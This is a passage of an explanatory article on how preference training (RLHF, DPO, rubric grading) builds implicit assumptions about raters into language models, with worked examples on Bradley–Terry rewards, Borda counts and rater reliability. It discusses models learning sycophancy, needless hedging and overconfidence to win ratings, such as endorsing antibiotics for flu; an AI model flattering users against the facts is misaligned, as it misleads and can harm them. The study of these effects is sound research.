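# What a language model implicitly assumes about the people who rate it

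## How human ratings train a language model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, which their developers tune partly on human judgments. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and training then makes answers like the chosen one more likely. A rater is anyone who makes such judgments, whether for pay or by pressing a feedback button in a product. A user is anyone the finished model answers, and may be unlike any of the raters. After this training, a model tends to behave as if it held beliefs about what raters know, what they want to hear and how closely they read. It then answers users as if the same beliefs applied to them.

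Suppose a user who has had flu for two days believes that antibiotics kill viruses and asks a chatbot to help persuade a doctor to prescribe antibiotics. One answer explains that flu is viral, antibiotics act only on bacteria, and the doctor may be able to offer an antiviral drug. Another calls antibiotics a sensible idea and drafts a polite, persuasive request. A rater sees the two answers side by side and has to choose one.

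A rater who knows the biology will probably choose the correction. A rater who shares the user's belief may choose the agreeable answer in good faith. A rater who knows better but is short of time may also choose it, noticing only that it does what the user asked. The mistaken rater and the hurried one leave the same record: the prompt, the two answers and a mark showing that the agreeable one was chosen.

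### The training stages

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next word or word fragment in an enormous amount of text. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic text from other models as pretraining material. Such text includes doctors' explanations of viruses and forum posts recommending leftover antibiotics. Nobody has rated the model's answers yet, so it has no rater to learn about, but it does learn how people talk to one another, including how they agree out of politeness.

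In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies prompts paired with example answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers. A person or another language model might write a good reply to the flu question. The model being trained receives the finished text but not the writer's qualifications, the time the reply took or the drafts the writer threw away.

The next step is preference training, a name for any stage that pushes the model towards answers raters prefer. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses the raters' choices, called preference data, to train a second model. This reward model predicts, as a single number, how much raters will like an answer. A formula called the Bradley–Terry model links those numbers to the raters' choices. When several raters have judged the same pair of answers, the developer first merges their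 verdicts, for instance by majority rule, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes. If three out of five raters chose the agreeable flu answer, the data used to train the reward model may record only that it won.

According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, the preference datasets open to outside analysis typically hold prompts, candidate answers and the recorded choice. Timestamps are common, but rater identifiers are unreliable, and workload, breaks, time on task and what the rater had read beforehand are usually absent. Standard practice is to treat each choice as a noisy measurement of one stable preference and to assume that the noise averages out over enough choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that averaging would not remove the effect of strain that pushes many raters in the same direction, though this is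 so far a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Outsiders often cannot tell how noisy the choices were, because most of the major RLHF papers gave no figures for agreement between raters in their methods sections, according to a review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026).

The last step of RLHF is policy optimization. The policy is the language model in training, viewed as a set of probabilities over the answers it could give to a prompt. It generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and training raises the probability of high-scoring answers, while a penalty keeps the policy from drifting far from its SFT version. No rater needs to read these answers, so anything the policy learns about raters at this step has to come through the scores. If the reward model has learned that agreeable medical answers get high ratings, agreeing with the flu patient gets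 a higher score, but the score doesn't show whether raters favored such answers out of ignorance or haste.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one. Dropping the reward model adds no information to the training signal, which still omits who made each comparison, how long they took and what they knew.

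The user, by contrast, is present throughout. The flu patient's prompt contains the false belief and perhaps signs of age, education or worry, and the policy can respond to all of these. A model therefore has far more evidence about its user than about its rater.

### Who does the rating

Developers publish little about their raters. Anthropic's system card reports that workers hired through data work platforms help with "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which scored the company's disclosures for its Claude 4 models, lists labelling services, paid contractors and users who opted in among the sources of training data. It gave Anthropic no credit on rater instructions or pay, because the company had published neither its current instructions nor its pay rates.

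*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), which draws on leaked documents, reports that contractors read real ChatGPT conversations to help improve OpenAI's models. Their work includes rating and criticizing the answers and looking for faults such as flattery. A follow-up, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), reports that OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors and that employers had dismissed some of them for having a chatbot do the work. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worse answer. A handful of anonymous accounts cannot show how common this is, but they do show that a recorded preference may not be what any person preferred.

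*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces an investigation by Varsha Bansal, who spoke to ten current and former Google raters at the contractor GlobalLogic. One described a task almost identical to the running case, in which raters see a prompt and two answers and choose the answer that better fits the guidelines. Another had her time limit for reading, checking and rating answers of about 500 words each cut from 30 minutes to 15. In December 2024 Google stopped letting contractors skip prompts outside their expertise, so they had to rate the parts they understood and note where they lacked expertise. Google replied that ratings are one of many aggregated measures and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, Google uses these ratings more to evaluate Gemini than to train it, and the raters' conditions are only indirect evidence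 about preference data. The Nation (2025) printed an estimate of as many as 12,000 such workers across seven to ten contractors.

A newer kind of job pays white-collar professionals to teach their own work to AI models, as The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows an underemployed writer and former content marketer, under the pseudonym Katya, through two projects at the data company Mercor, which counts about 30,000 professionals at work on its platform each week. On the first project, several hundred people wrote questions, ideal answers and long lists of criteria for what made an answer ideal. On the second, Katya rated chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. She worked until she had to sleep, judging the chatbot in place of its users, many of whom seemed to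 be on another continent, practising their English in Malaysia and Vietnam.

Even a careful, well-informed rater has to know whose judgment to give. Coyne separates three roles. Raters may extend the developers' own judgments to new cases, supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or decide with some authority of their own as representatives of the public. OpenAI gave raters the first role in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and counted it against candidates if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. That same year, Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Judging which flu answer is true is also a different job from judging which is more helpful. Many instructions don't specify the rater's role, and Coyne suspects that this partly explains why raters so often disagree.

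With a written list of criteria, or rubric, such as the one Katya's colleagues wrote, a language model can act as the grader and check an answer point by point. A grader is whatever assigns the score in training, whether a person, a reward model, a program or another language model. A rubric for the flu question might cover whether the answer states that antibiotics do not act on viruses, whether it mentions antivirals, and whether it stays courteous. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. In experiments on medicine and science, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that scoring by criterion worked better than having a grader give each answer a single overall rating.

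The grader can be a small model. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a judge with 1.7 billion parameters to raise a policy's score on a science rubric from 0.232 to 0.643. A judge with 8 billion parameters that wrote out its verdicts got the policy to 0.594 and took over ten times as long to judge. Constitutional AI, an older, related method, has a language model apply general principles that people chose. In both methods, people set the criteria in advance instead of rating each answer. An expert who writes a rubric can make sure that the antibiotic error loses points every time, but a fault that the expert did not foresee may go unpenalized.

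### Three senses of "assume"

The claim that a model assumes something about raters can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The statement that a language model assumes something about its raters can be a claim about the training formula. A reward model that gives each answer one number, the same for everybody, treats all raters as if they judged answers by the same standard, whatever the raters are really like. One establishes this by reading the formula and working out what would have to be true of raters for it to be correct, not by experimenting on the finished model.

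The claim that a model gives answers a particular sort of rater would score highly is a claim about behaviour, and testing it requires controlled comparisons. Suppose a model correctly explains that antibiotics don't work on viruses when someone asks a neutral question about flu, but endorses antibiotics when the user is keen on them. It behaves as if raters reward agreement, but that result fits an ignorant rater, a hurried rater and a rater who dislikes seeing users contradicted. Telling them apart takes further tests, such as using errors that only a specialist would spot or errors buried late in a long answer. Tracing the habit to raters also requires comparing the model before and after preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison on three open models and disputes that preference training is the main source of flattery.

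The strongest claim is that the model represents raters internally. Its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, would have to carry information about a rater, and that information would have to affect the answer. Researchers look for the information with a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained on the activations. Because a probe can find information that the model never uses, they also try steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations and watching whether behaviour changes. Yang and colleagues took 450 questions in which a user states an opinion, compared the activations for answers that agreed with the user and answers that did not, and extracted a direction for sycophancy in each model. They then confirmed that steering along this direction could increase or decrease flattery. This is good evidence that the models represent something about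 agreeing with a user, but the experiment did not test whether they represent a rater.

A model can behave as if its raters were careless without representing a careless rater. If hurried raters favour long, tidy answers, training makes such answers more probable, and that habit alone can produce the whole effect. The habit and the representation call for different remedies, because a model's representation of its raters can be corrected only if it has one.

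### Flattery, hedging and overconfidence

Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising a user when the facts call for correction or qualification. The draft letter asking for antibiotics is sycophantic because the belief behind it is false. The same warmth towards a user who correctly thinks flu is viral would simply be polite. A policy can become sycophantic if it learns to give answers that suit a rater who enjoys agreement or cannot recognize the mistake, when the actual user mostly wants to get well.

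Hedging is wording that expresses doubt or avoids commitment, whether or not the doubt is warranted. A reply that antibiotics "may not be right for everyone" suits a rater who penalizes definite statements that turn out wrong but doesn't penalize vague ones. It leaves out what the flu patient needs to know, which is that antibiotics don't work against flu. Other doubts in the same conversation are warranted, since nobody can be sure from a chat message that the illness is flu.

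Overconfidence means expressing more certainty than the model's accuracy supports. An answer that corrects the user can still be overconfident, for example if it also promises that the user will be well by Friday. Overconfidence suits a rater who cannot check the claim and mistakes a firm tone for knowledge. The same model can be overconfident on one subject and evasive on another, depending on what raters rewarded in each.

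In all of these cases, the implied picture of the rater can go wrong in two ways. Training may distort the raters' preferences, so that the policy flatters more than any of them wanted. Or it may reproduce their preferences faithfully and still fail because the user has different needs. More ratings from the same people might help with the distortion, but they would do little to help a user with flu if all the raters believed that antibiotics treat it.

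## What the standard reward formula assumes about raters

The Bradley–Terry model, which links rewards to raters' choices, goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Write x for the prompt, y and y′ for two answers to it, and r(x, y) for the reward of answer y. The probability that a rater prefers y to y′ is then

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

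The function σ turns a difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

To fit the rewards, the developer assigns each recorded choice a penalty of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). The penalty is 0.05 if the chosen answer is 3 points ahead and 3.05 if it is 3 points behind. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total penalty, or loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Only differences matter, since adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities. When many raters judge the same pair and a share p of them choose y, the loss is lowest when y's reward minus the other answer's reward equals ln(p / (1 − p)).

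DPO uses the same formula, so it makes the same assumptions about raters. It replaces r(x, y) with β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), which is a constant times the log of the ratio between the answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the policy's starting version.

### The rater the formula describes

The reward depends only on the prompt and the answer, so the formula assumes that all raters share one taste and that this taste doesn't change over time. If two raters disagree, or one rater changes her mind, the formula treats the difference as chance, as if each choice were the toss of a coin weighted by the reward difference. Adding up the penalties for the individual choices also assumes that the choices are independent, given the rewards. The formula further assumes that each choice is a judgment of the answer itself, unaffected by what the rater happened to know, how tired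 she was or how she understood the instructions.

The formula also assumes that the difference in reward alone determines how often raters make mistakes, so all raters err equally often on pairs with the same reward difference. Because each reward is a single number, the formula puts all answers in one order and can't represent a rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, notes that people do have such circular preferences when a different quality stands out in each pair.

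Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) proved in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* that if a rater does choose this way, the best-fitting reward recovers the rater's underlying preferences exactly, up to a constant. They also tested the method on an artificial rater, and with about 33,000 comparisons the fitted reward closely matched the preferences they had programmed in.

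Few developers argue that their raters are like this. According to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), reward modelling relies on the assumption widely and "unconsciously". *From Approximation to Emergence* defends the formula more modestly, as a local approximation, without claiming that human values are literally single numbers. How good the approximation is depends on why raters disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the disagreements in human-labelled preference datasets into ten categories and found that most came from things like underspecified tasks and differing tastes in style. Adding more raters won't remove these disagreements, because they aren't random.

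### Sixty mild preferences against forty strong ones

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan. The flattering answer is praise, and the frank answer is a warning that the plan will probably lose money. Of the raters, 60% mildly prefer the flattering answer, valuing it at 1 and the frank one at 0. The other 40% strongly prefer the frank answer, valuing it at 10 and the flattering one at 0. Economists call these values utilities.

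If every rater reliably picks the answer worth more to them, the flattering answer wins 60% of the comparisons, and the fitted reward gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41 in favour of flattery. But the frank answer has the higher average utility, at 0.4 × 10 = 4 compared with 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for the flattering one. A policy that maximizes the fitted reward will flatter, even though frankness would do raters more than six times as much good on average. This mismatch doesn't come from rater error, and collecting more comparisons would not remove it.

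The 10 disappears because a click doesn't record how strongly a rater prefers an answer. Raters' mistakes restore a little of that information. Suppose each rater makes mistakes at the rate the Bradley–Terry formula predicts from his or her own utilities. The mild camp picks flattery only 73% of the time, because its utilities differ by just 1, while the strong camp almost never makes a mistake. Flattery's share falls to 0.6 × 0.73, or 44%, and the fitted gap now favours frankness by about 0.25. Doubling every utility in the formula makes all the raters twice as consistent, but it raises flattery's share to 53%, so in this example more careful raters produce a worse reward model.

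In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) studied how well a developer can serve raters using such information. They describe the fitted reward as belonging to a "mythical" user whose utility best explains everybody's choices, and they compare the average utility a method achieves with the best achievable. Utilities range from 0 to 1, and a number β measures how sharply choices follow them. They proved that when each person supplies a single comparison, every method loses a factor of at least about β/2 in the worst case. At β = 10, that leaves at most about a fifth of the best achievable average utility. RLHF can do much worse, because its loss can grow exponentially in β when the policy has to stay near its starting version. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that is preferred at least half the time against any other, achieves the best possible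 guarantee. These are worst cases, and a real group of raters may never come near them.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the general account of what happens when the formula leaves out something that affected the rater's choice, which the paper calls hidden context. Hidden context can be the rater's identity, a passing lapse of judgment, or the instruction the rater was following. The paper's example is a chatbot for college applicants that learns from customer feedback. Most of the customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US grants for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This saves most applicants a few seconds, but a poor applicant who doesn't hear about the grants may miss the chance to go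 to college.

They proved that, with hidden context, the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from the theory of voting. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other answers, assuming that all pairs come up equally often. Setting the slope of the loss to zero shows that, at the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its observed one. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the two rankings agree. A small term that keeps rewards from growing too large changes the numbers but not the order.

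With only two answers, the Borda count is a majority vote, but adding a third answer can overturn the majority. If the business plan also gets a clumsy but honest reply, the mild camp might rank the replies, from best to worst, as flattering, frank, clumsy, and the strong camp as frank, clumsy, flattering. If raters reliably choose the reply they rank higher, the win rates are as follows.

| Answer | Against flattering | Against frank | Against clumsy | Average |
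|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Frank | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Clumsy | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The frank answer now has the highest reward, though 60% of raters still prefer the flattering one to it. Raters' preferences haven't changed; the developer only added another answer to the comparisons. An answer's reward therefore depends partly on which alternatives raters saw.

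The table also shows why raters may have a reason to lie. If the mild camp pretends to prefer the clumsy answer to the frank one, the frank answer's average drops to 40% and the flattering answer wins with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF inherits this weakness from the Borda count, where it has long been known from elections. A contractor paid by the hour has little to gain from lying this way, but a user pressing feedback buttons might benefit.

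Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, the Borda count ranks answers the same way as average utility if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each answer independently. The rankings can differ when the hidden context affects some answers more than others, as income does with Pell Grants. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, however many it has. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the same point about learning an average reward from anonymous data. Giving extreme preferences little weight can be an advantage, since a chatbot that served whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

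Their remedy, distributional preference learning, has the reward model give each answer a spread of possible scores instead of a single score. In the simpler version, the spread is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A wide spread indicates that an answer's value depends on something missing from the reward model's input.

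They tested the idea on Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters chose the more helpful answer in one half and the less harmful one in the other. The answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the researchers trained on the helpfulness half, 77% on the harmlessness half and only 53% on both together. The method thus detected that information was missing, without labels showing which half each comparison came from. The researchers then tested jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of them. A version that allowed a more flexible spread of scores did so for 32.1% when it ranked answers by their average score, but for only 13.4% when it ranked them by a score near the bottom of the spread. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was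 66.2%, against 68.2% for the standard model.

The spread is useful mainly as a warning, and someone still has to decide how to respond. One option is to rank answers by their near-worst scores, which protects whichever group dislikes an answer most. For the business plan, the spread could show that raters are split over flattery, but not that one side cares ten times as much, because clicks don't record how strongly a rater prefers an answer.

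*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that data on how long each choice took can help recover the average preference of an anonymous group, on the theory that people decide faster when they care more. The method assumes that all raters need the same amount of evidence before they choose, so a hurried rater could appear to have strong preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports that pairwise choices cannot reveal which types of rater a group contains, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more answers.

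When raters have opposing tastes, a model that assumes a single rater can learn a compromise instead of favouring one side. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated one rater who loves iced coffee and one who loves hot coffee, pooled their choices without labelling who made them, and fitted such a model. It learned to serve lukewarm coffee. When they repeated the exercise with text, using one artificial rater that favoured short sentences and one that favoured long ones, the model produced many medium-length sentences that suited neither. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to clean up preference data, reports that reward models trained on pairs with opposite preferences tended to rely on irrelevant cues such as text format.

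### Errors that raters share

The formula can fail when raters' tastes differ, and also when raters make the same mistake. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's framework is useful for the second case, even to someone who doubts their hypothesis about strain. They let the reward depend on the rater's state s at the moment of judging, so that in state s the probability of preferring y is σ(r(x, y | s) − r(x, y′ | s)). The reward model is not given s, so it fits the average of these probabilities over all the states in which raters worked.

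Suppose that raters in a normal state choose y with probability p₀, that a fraction f of the judgments come from an altered state, and that this state raises the probability by δ. The average probability is then p₀ + fδ. If altered states shift different raters in different directions, the shifts tend to cancel, as the standard picture assumes. If they mostly shift raters in the same direction, collecting more judgments makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the error fδ. For example, with p₀ = 0.5, f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, raters choose y 53% of the time instead of 50%, and the fitted reward difference is about 0.12 instead of 0.

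A related but separate problem is that raters who work side by side may also vary together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each cluster, carry about as much information as 48 independent raters. This correlation makes the 3-point shift harder to detect, though it doesn't cause or enlarge it. The standard error on an even split is 1.6 points with 1,000 independent choices, which gives an auditor a fair chance of noticing the shift, but it rises to 7 points with the equivalent of 48, too large to tell the shift from noise. All the inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters.

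The arithmetic applies to any influence that raters share, such as a tiring shift, an ambiguous instruction or the popular belief that antibiotics cure flu. Checking agreement among raters won't reveal the resulting errors, because raters who make the same mistake will agree with one another.

### Estimating how reliable each rater is

A natural fix is to add a term for each rater to the formula. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the reward difference by a trust value α for each rater, giving P = σ(α(r − r′)). The paper tests this on simulated control tasks, not language models. A rater who usually agrees with the reward being learned gets a positive α, while the α of a rater who clicks at random drifts towards zero. A rater who is consistently wrong gets a negative α, and the method then treats the option they rejected as the better one.

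Reversing the sign of every reward and every α leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so it is impossible to tell from the choices alone whether the raters are a good majority with a few saboteurs or a bad majority with a few honest people. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by assuming that reliable raters outnumber contrary ones. Under that condition, their method found the correct signs in about 99% of synthetic tests. But if most raters of the flu question trusted antibiotics, the method would treat the doctors as unreliable.

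For language models, *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) alternates between estimating how reliable each rater is and estimating how likely each recorded choice is to be correct. Suppose a rater with an estimated reliability of 80% chooses an answer that the current policy gives a 10% chance of being the better one. The choice is then correct with probability (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 31%, so training leans towards the answer the rater rejected. The method raised win rates by up to 7 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model compares answers. It requires a record of which rater made each choice, and it is guaranteed to find each rater's true reliability only if the policy's probabilities are already perfectly calibrated. It also assumes that every comparison has one correct outcome, so if most raters preferred flattery, a minority who preferred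 frank answers would look the same as people who keep misclicking.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) object that standard training treats a 3–2 vote just like a 5–0 vote. They collect several judgments per comparison and estimate a table for each rater showing how often that rater reports a win, a loss or a tie when the underlying preference is something else. Comparisons on which reliable raters agree then count for more in training, though under their formula even a badly split comparison keeps at least half of the maximum weight. Collecting several judgments per comparison costs money, but *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains why either repeated judgments or some further structure is necessary. A single choice is like one coin toss, which isn't enough to work out how biased the coin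 is.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, model the attentiveness of product users, who judge answers to their own questions and whom nobody can test or supervise. They propose showing each user one answer from a strong model and one from a weak model. An attentive user picks the strong model's answer more often, while one who clicks at random picks it half the time. If μ is the strong model's true win rate and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1, the user picks the strong model's answer with probability 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

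A user who picks the strong model 60% of the time could be fully attentive, with μ at 0.6, or mostly clicking at random, with μ at 1 and η at 0.2, and the choices alone can't distinguish the two cases. Cai and Li therefore take μ as known and suggest having experts judge a few dozen comparisons to estimate it. They tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 choices each, with a reward model standing in for a perfectly attentive person. Dropping the least attentive fifth of users raised the trained policy's win rate over its starting version from 63% to 67% in one setting and from 67% to 68% in another. When both answers came from the same model, filtering did not help, though filtering by the users' true attentiveness would have raised the win rate from 59% to 67%.

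The simulation involved no real people, so it can't show whether people who pick the weaker model's answers are inattentive. Some may simply like its style. If the weaker model is more flattering, a user who reads every word and enjoys the praise gets a low η, and the filter discards their choices. A developer trying to reduce flattery might welcome that, but the filter would be removing those choices because of the user's taste, not because of inattention. The alternative is to fit a separate reward for each person instead of one for everyone, which has its own difficulties.

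### What a rating is for

All of these methods need a standard for judging whether a rater is unreliable, and Coyne's three roles for raters supply different ones. If raters are there to extend the designers' judgment, the right answer is the one the designers would have picked. In the 60–40 split over the business plan, if the designers wanted frankness, 60% of the raters were wrong and the designers may overrule them. It is then reasonable to assume one shared taste, because the target is the designers' taste and disagreement is noise around it. The right check is to test raters against answers the designers have already marked, and the raters' average utility is irrelevant.

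If ratings are evidence of a fact, such as whether antibiotics act on flu, there is again a single right answer, and the majority's accuracy depends on whether raters know the subject and err independently. A majority of 101 independent raters who are each right 60% of the time will be right about 98% of the time. If they all learned the same mistake at school, asking 101 of them is no better than asking one.

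Ratings can also be evidence of what a community likes, in which case the 60–40 split is the result to preserve. The Bradley–Terry model preserves it for a single pair if the developer enters each vote separately, since a gap of 0.41 corresponds to 60%, but merging the votes into one majority verdict first discards it. Coyne advises against judging such raters by how well they agree with one another, because people in a community with mixed tastes should disagree. For the same reason, a reliability score that marks down the minority distorts the evidence.

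When raters have authority to decide, their choices are votes, and the Borda count becomes an electoral system that nobody chose. Ignoring how strongly the minority feels may then not be an error, since one person, one vote is designed to ignore it. But it would be wrong to use an unrepresentative panel, or for a developer to remove voters for disagreeing. Coyne also warns of companies that present their raters as independent judges while keeping the final say, which makes the raters seem responsible for bad answers they had no power to prevent.

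A single click can involve more than one role. Whether antibiotics act on flu is a matter of fact, so Coyne would treat ratings on it as evidence. The warmth of the reply is a matter of style, on which the designers are entitled to their own preference. When a rater picks the agreeable answer for its tone, the choice also counts in favor of its medical claim. Coyne advises collecting separate ratings for separate qualities, each under the role that suits it. Someone must still decide how much each quality should count, and combining them into a single reward number sets those weights even if nobody has considered them.

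## Reading raters' tastes out of preference data and reward models

Researchers can try to recover those weights from the raters' choices or from the reward model a developer fitted to those choices. When the agreeable flu answer is preferred, they want to know whether the raters were rewarding agreement, courtesy, brevity or something else. A single choice can't show which, because any two answers differ in many ways.

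### Describing preference data in words

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) reversed Constitutional AI by starting with the judgments and looking for a short list of principles that would reproduce them. A language model reads each pair of answers with the rater's choice and proposes rules that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups near-duplicates, keeps one rule from each group and has a language model work out which answer, if any, each rule would select in every pair. The program then drops rules that are relevant to fewer than a tenth of the pairs or don't help predict the choices. The best of the remaining rules become the "constitution".

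To test the list, a language model uses it to predict choices that were not used to write it. Findeis and colleagues used human judgments from AlpacaEval, with 65 pairs for writing the list and another 65 for testing it. Without a list, the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o already matched most of the raters' choices, so a good score would have proved little. They also reversed every label to see whether the method could recover tastes that differed from the model's usual choices. GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed choices rose from 27% without a list to 66% with one. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same lists.

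A list of principles can seem to explain raters well or badly depending on which model applies it. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) argues that the score should be attributed to a "constitution–executor system", since the language model decides which principles matter and what to do when they conflict. Findeis and colleagues themselves warn that the list loses information and that other lists could fit the same data.

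Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, rely less on a language model's guesses about raters' reasons. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that reflects its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild this difference from 32 features, only about four of which are active for a typical pair. A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes how the answers differ, for example "uses emojis". A second language model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if those judgments correlate with its activity. They then use logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changes the chance that raters prefer an answer, after allowing for length.

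The steps before the regression don't use ratings, and they show which preferences the ratings could reveal. If both answers flatter the user, or neither does, the rater's choice can't show whether they like flattery. Movva and colleagues use "measurable preferences" for the traits that vary within pairs and "expressed preferences" for the traits that predict raters' choices. They compared two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose raters had the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers come from 21 language models and differ mainly in tone and in whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's answers come from one model prompted to give four answers with diverse values, so they differ more in content.

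The table gives some of the expressed preferences that Movva and colleagues found.

| Dataset | Source of the choices | Traits, with the change in win rate in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Direct advice instead of a clarifying question (+7); uncertainty or deflection (−14) |
| PRISM | Raters encouraged to discuss contentious topics | Neutral, formal tone (+9); refusal to give an opinion on a controversial topic (−14) |
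| LMArena | Visitors to a website that compares chatbots | Headings, lists and bold type (+19); refusal of the request (−31) |
| Community Alignment | Raters in conversations about values | Optimism without criticism (+12); emphasis on sustainability (−34) |
| Reddit | Forum users' upvotes | Definitive, unqualified answer (+8); informal language or slang (+7) |

The same trait can help an answer in one dataset and hurt it in another. A critical stance that stresses harms makes an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and less likely in Community Alignment. Flippant jokes help on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in HH-RLHF. Developers often pool such datasets, so they fit one reward model to groups of raters with opposite tastes.

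To check how much the features capture, Movva and colleagues used them to predict raters' choices. On average, the features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. They achieved 93% on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so they don't describe much of what swayed Anthropic's crowdworkers. The researchers also compared the features with 5,000 explanations that Community Alignment raters had written for their choices. A language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features. It also found a match for 33.3% when given four randomly chosen inactive features, which suggests it was a lenient judge.

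In a third check, Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the feature for refusals was strongest, then trained a reward model on the altered data. In such pairs, one answer declines a toxic request and the other often complies. The reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), and its other scores held steady. The original labels on those pairs had evidently made the reward model favour unsafe answers, whatever the voters' reasons for choosing them.

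Movva and colleagues also compared the two methods on five datasets, using the ten leading traits each method found in each dataset. Of the 50 traits from their method, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI, the older method, tended to find broader principles and missed the LMArena voters' dislike of refusals. But it did better in a joint test on safety data from Peking University, by 8 traits to 4, so the two methods may be more useful together.

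Neither method can show that a trait caused a choice. In Community Alignment, answers that mentioned sustainability did 34 points worse. That may not reflect hostility to environmentalism, since 75% of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to the prompts. Irrelevance may not fully explain the effect, because its size varied with raters' politics and country. Whatever the cause, a reward model could learn to mark down answers that mention sustainability even when the user has asked about it.

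The method can also barely detect factual errors. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because raters might choose mainly by correctness there, and embeddings probably don't capture it. For answers about flu, the features might show that raters like warmth or dislike contradiction, but probably not that they chose a false statement about antibiotics.

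### Changing one trait at a time

A more direct test of whether flattery earns a higher score is to write the same answer with and without it and score both. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for sycophancy, vagueness, jargon, length and list formatting. In one prompt, a user asks whether modern art isn't just lazy compared with classical techniques. The sycophantic answer validates the user's view and mirrors the user's language.

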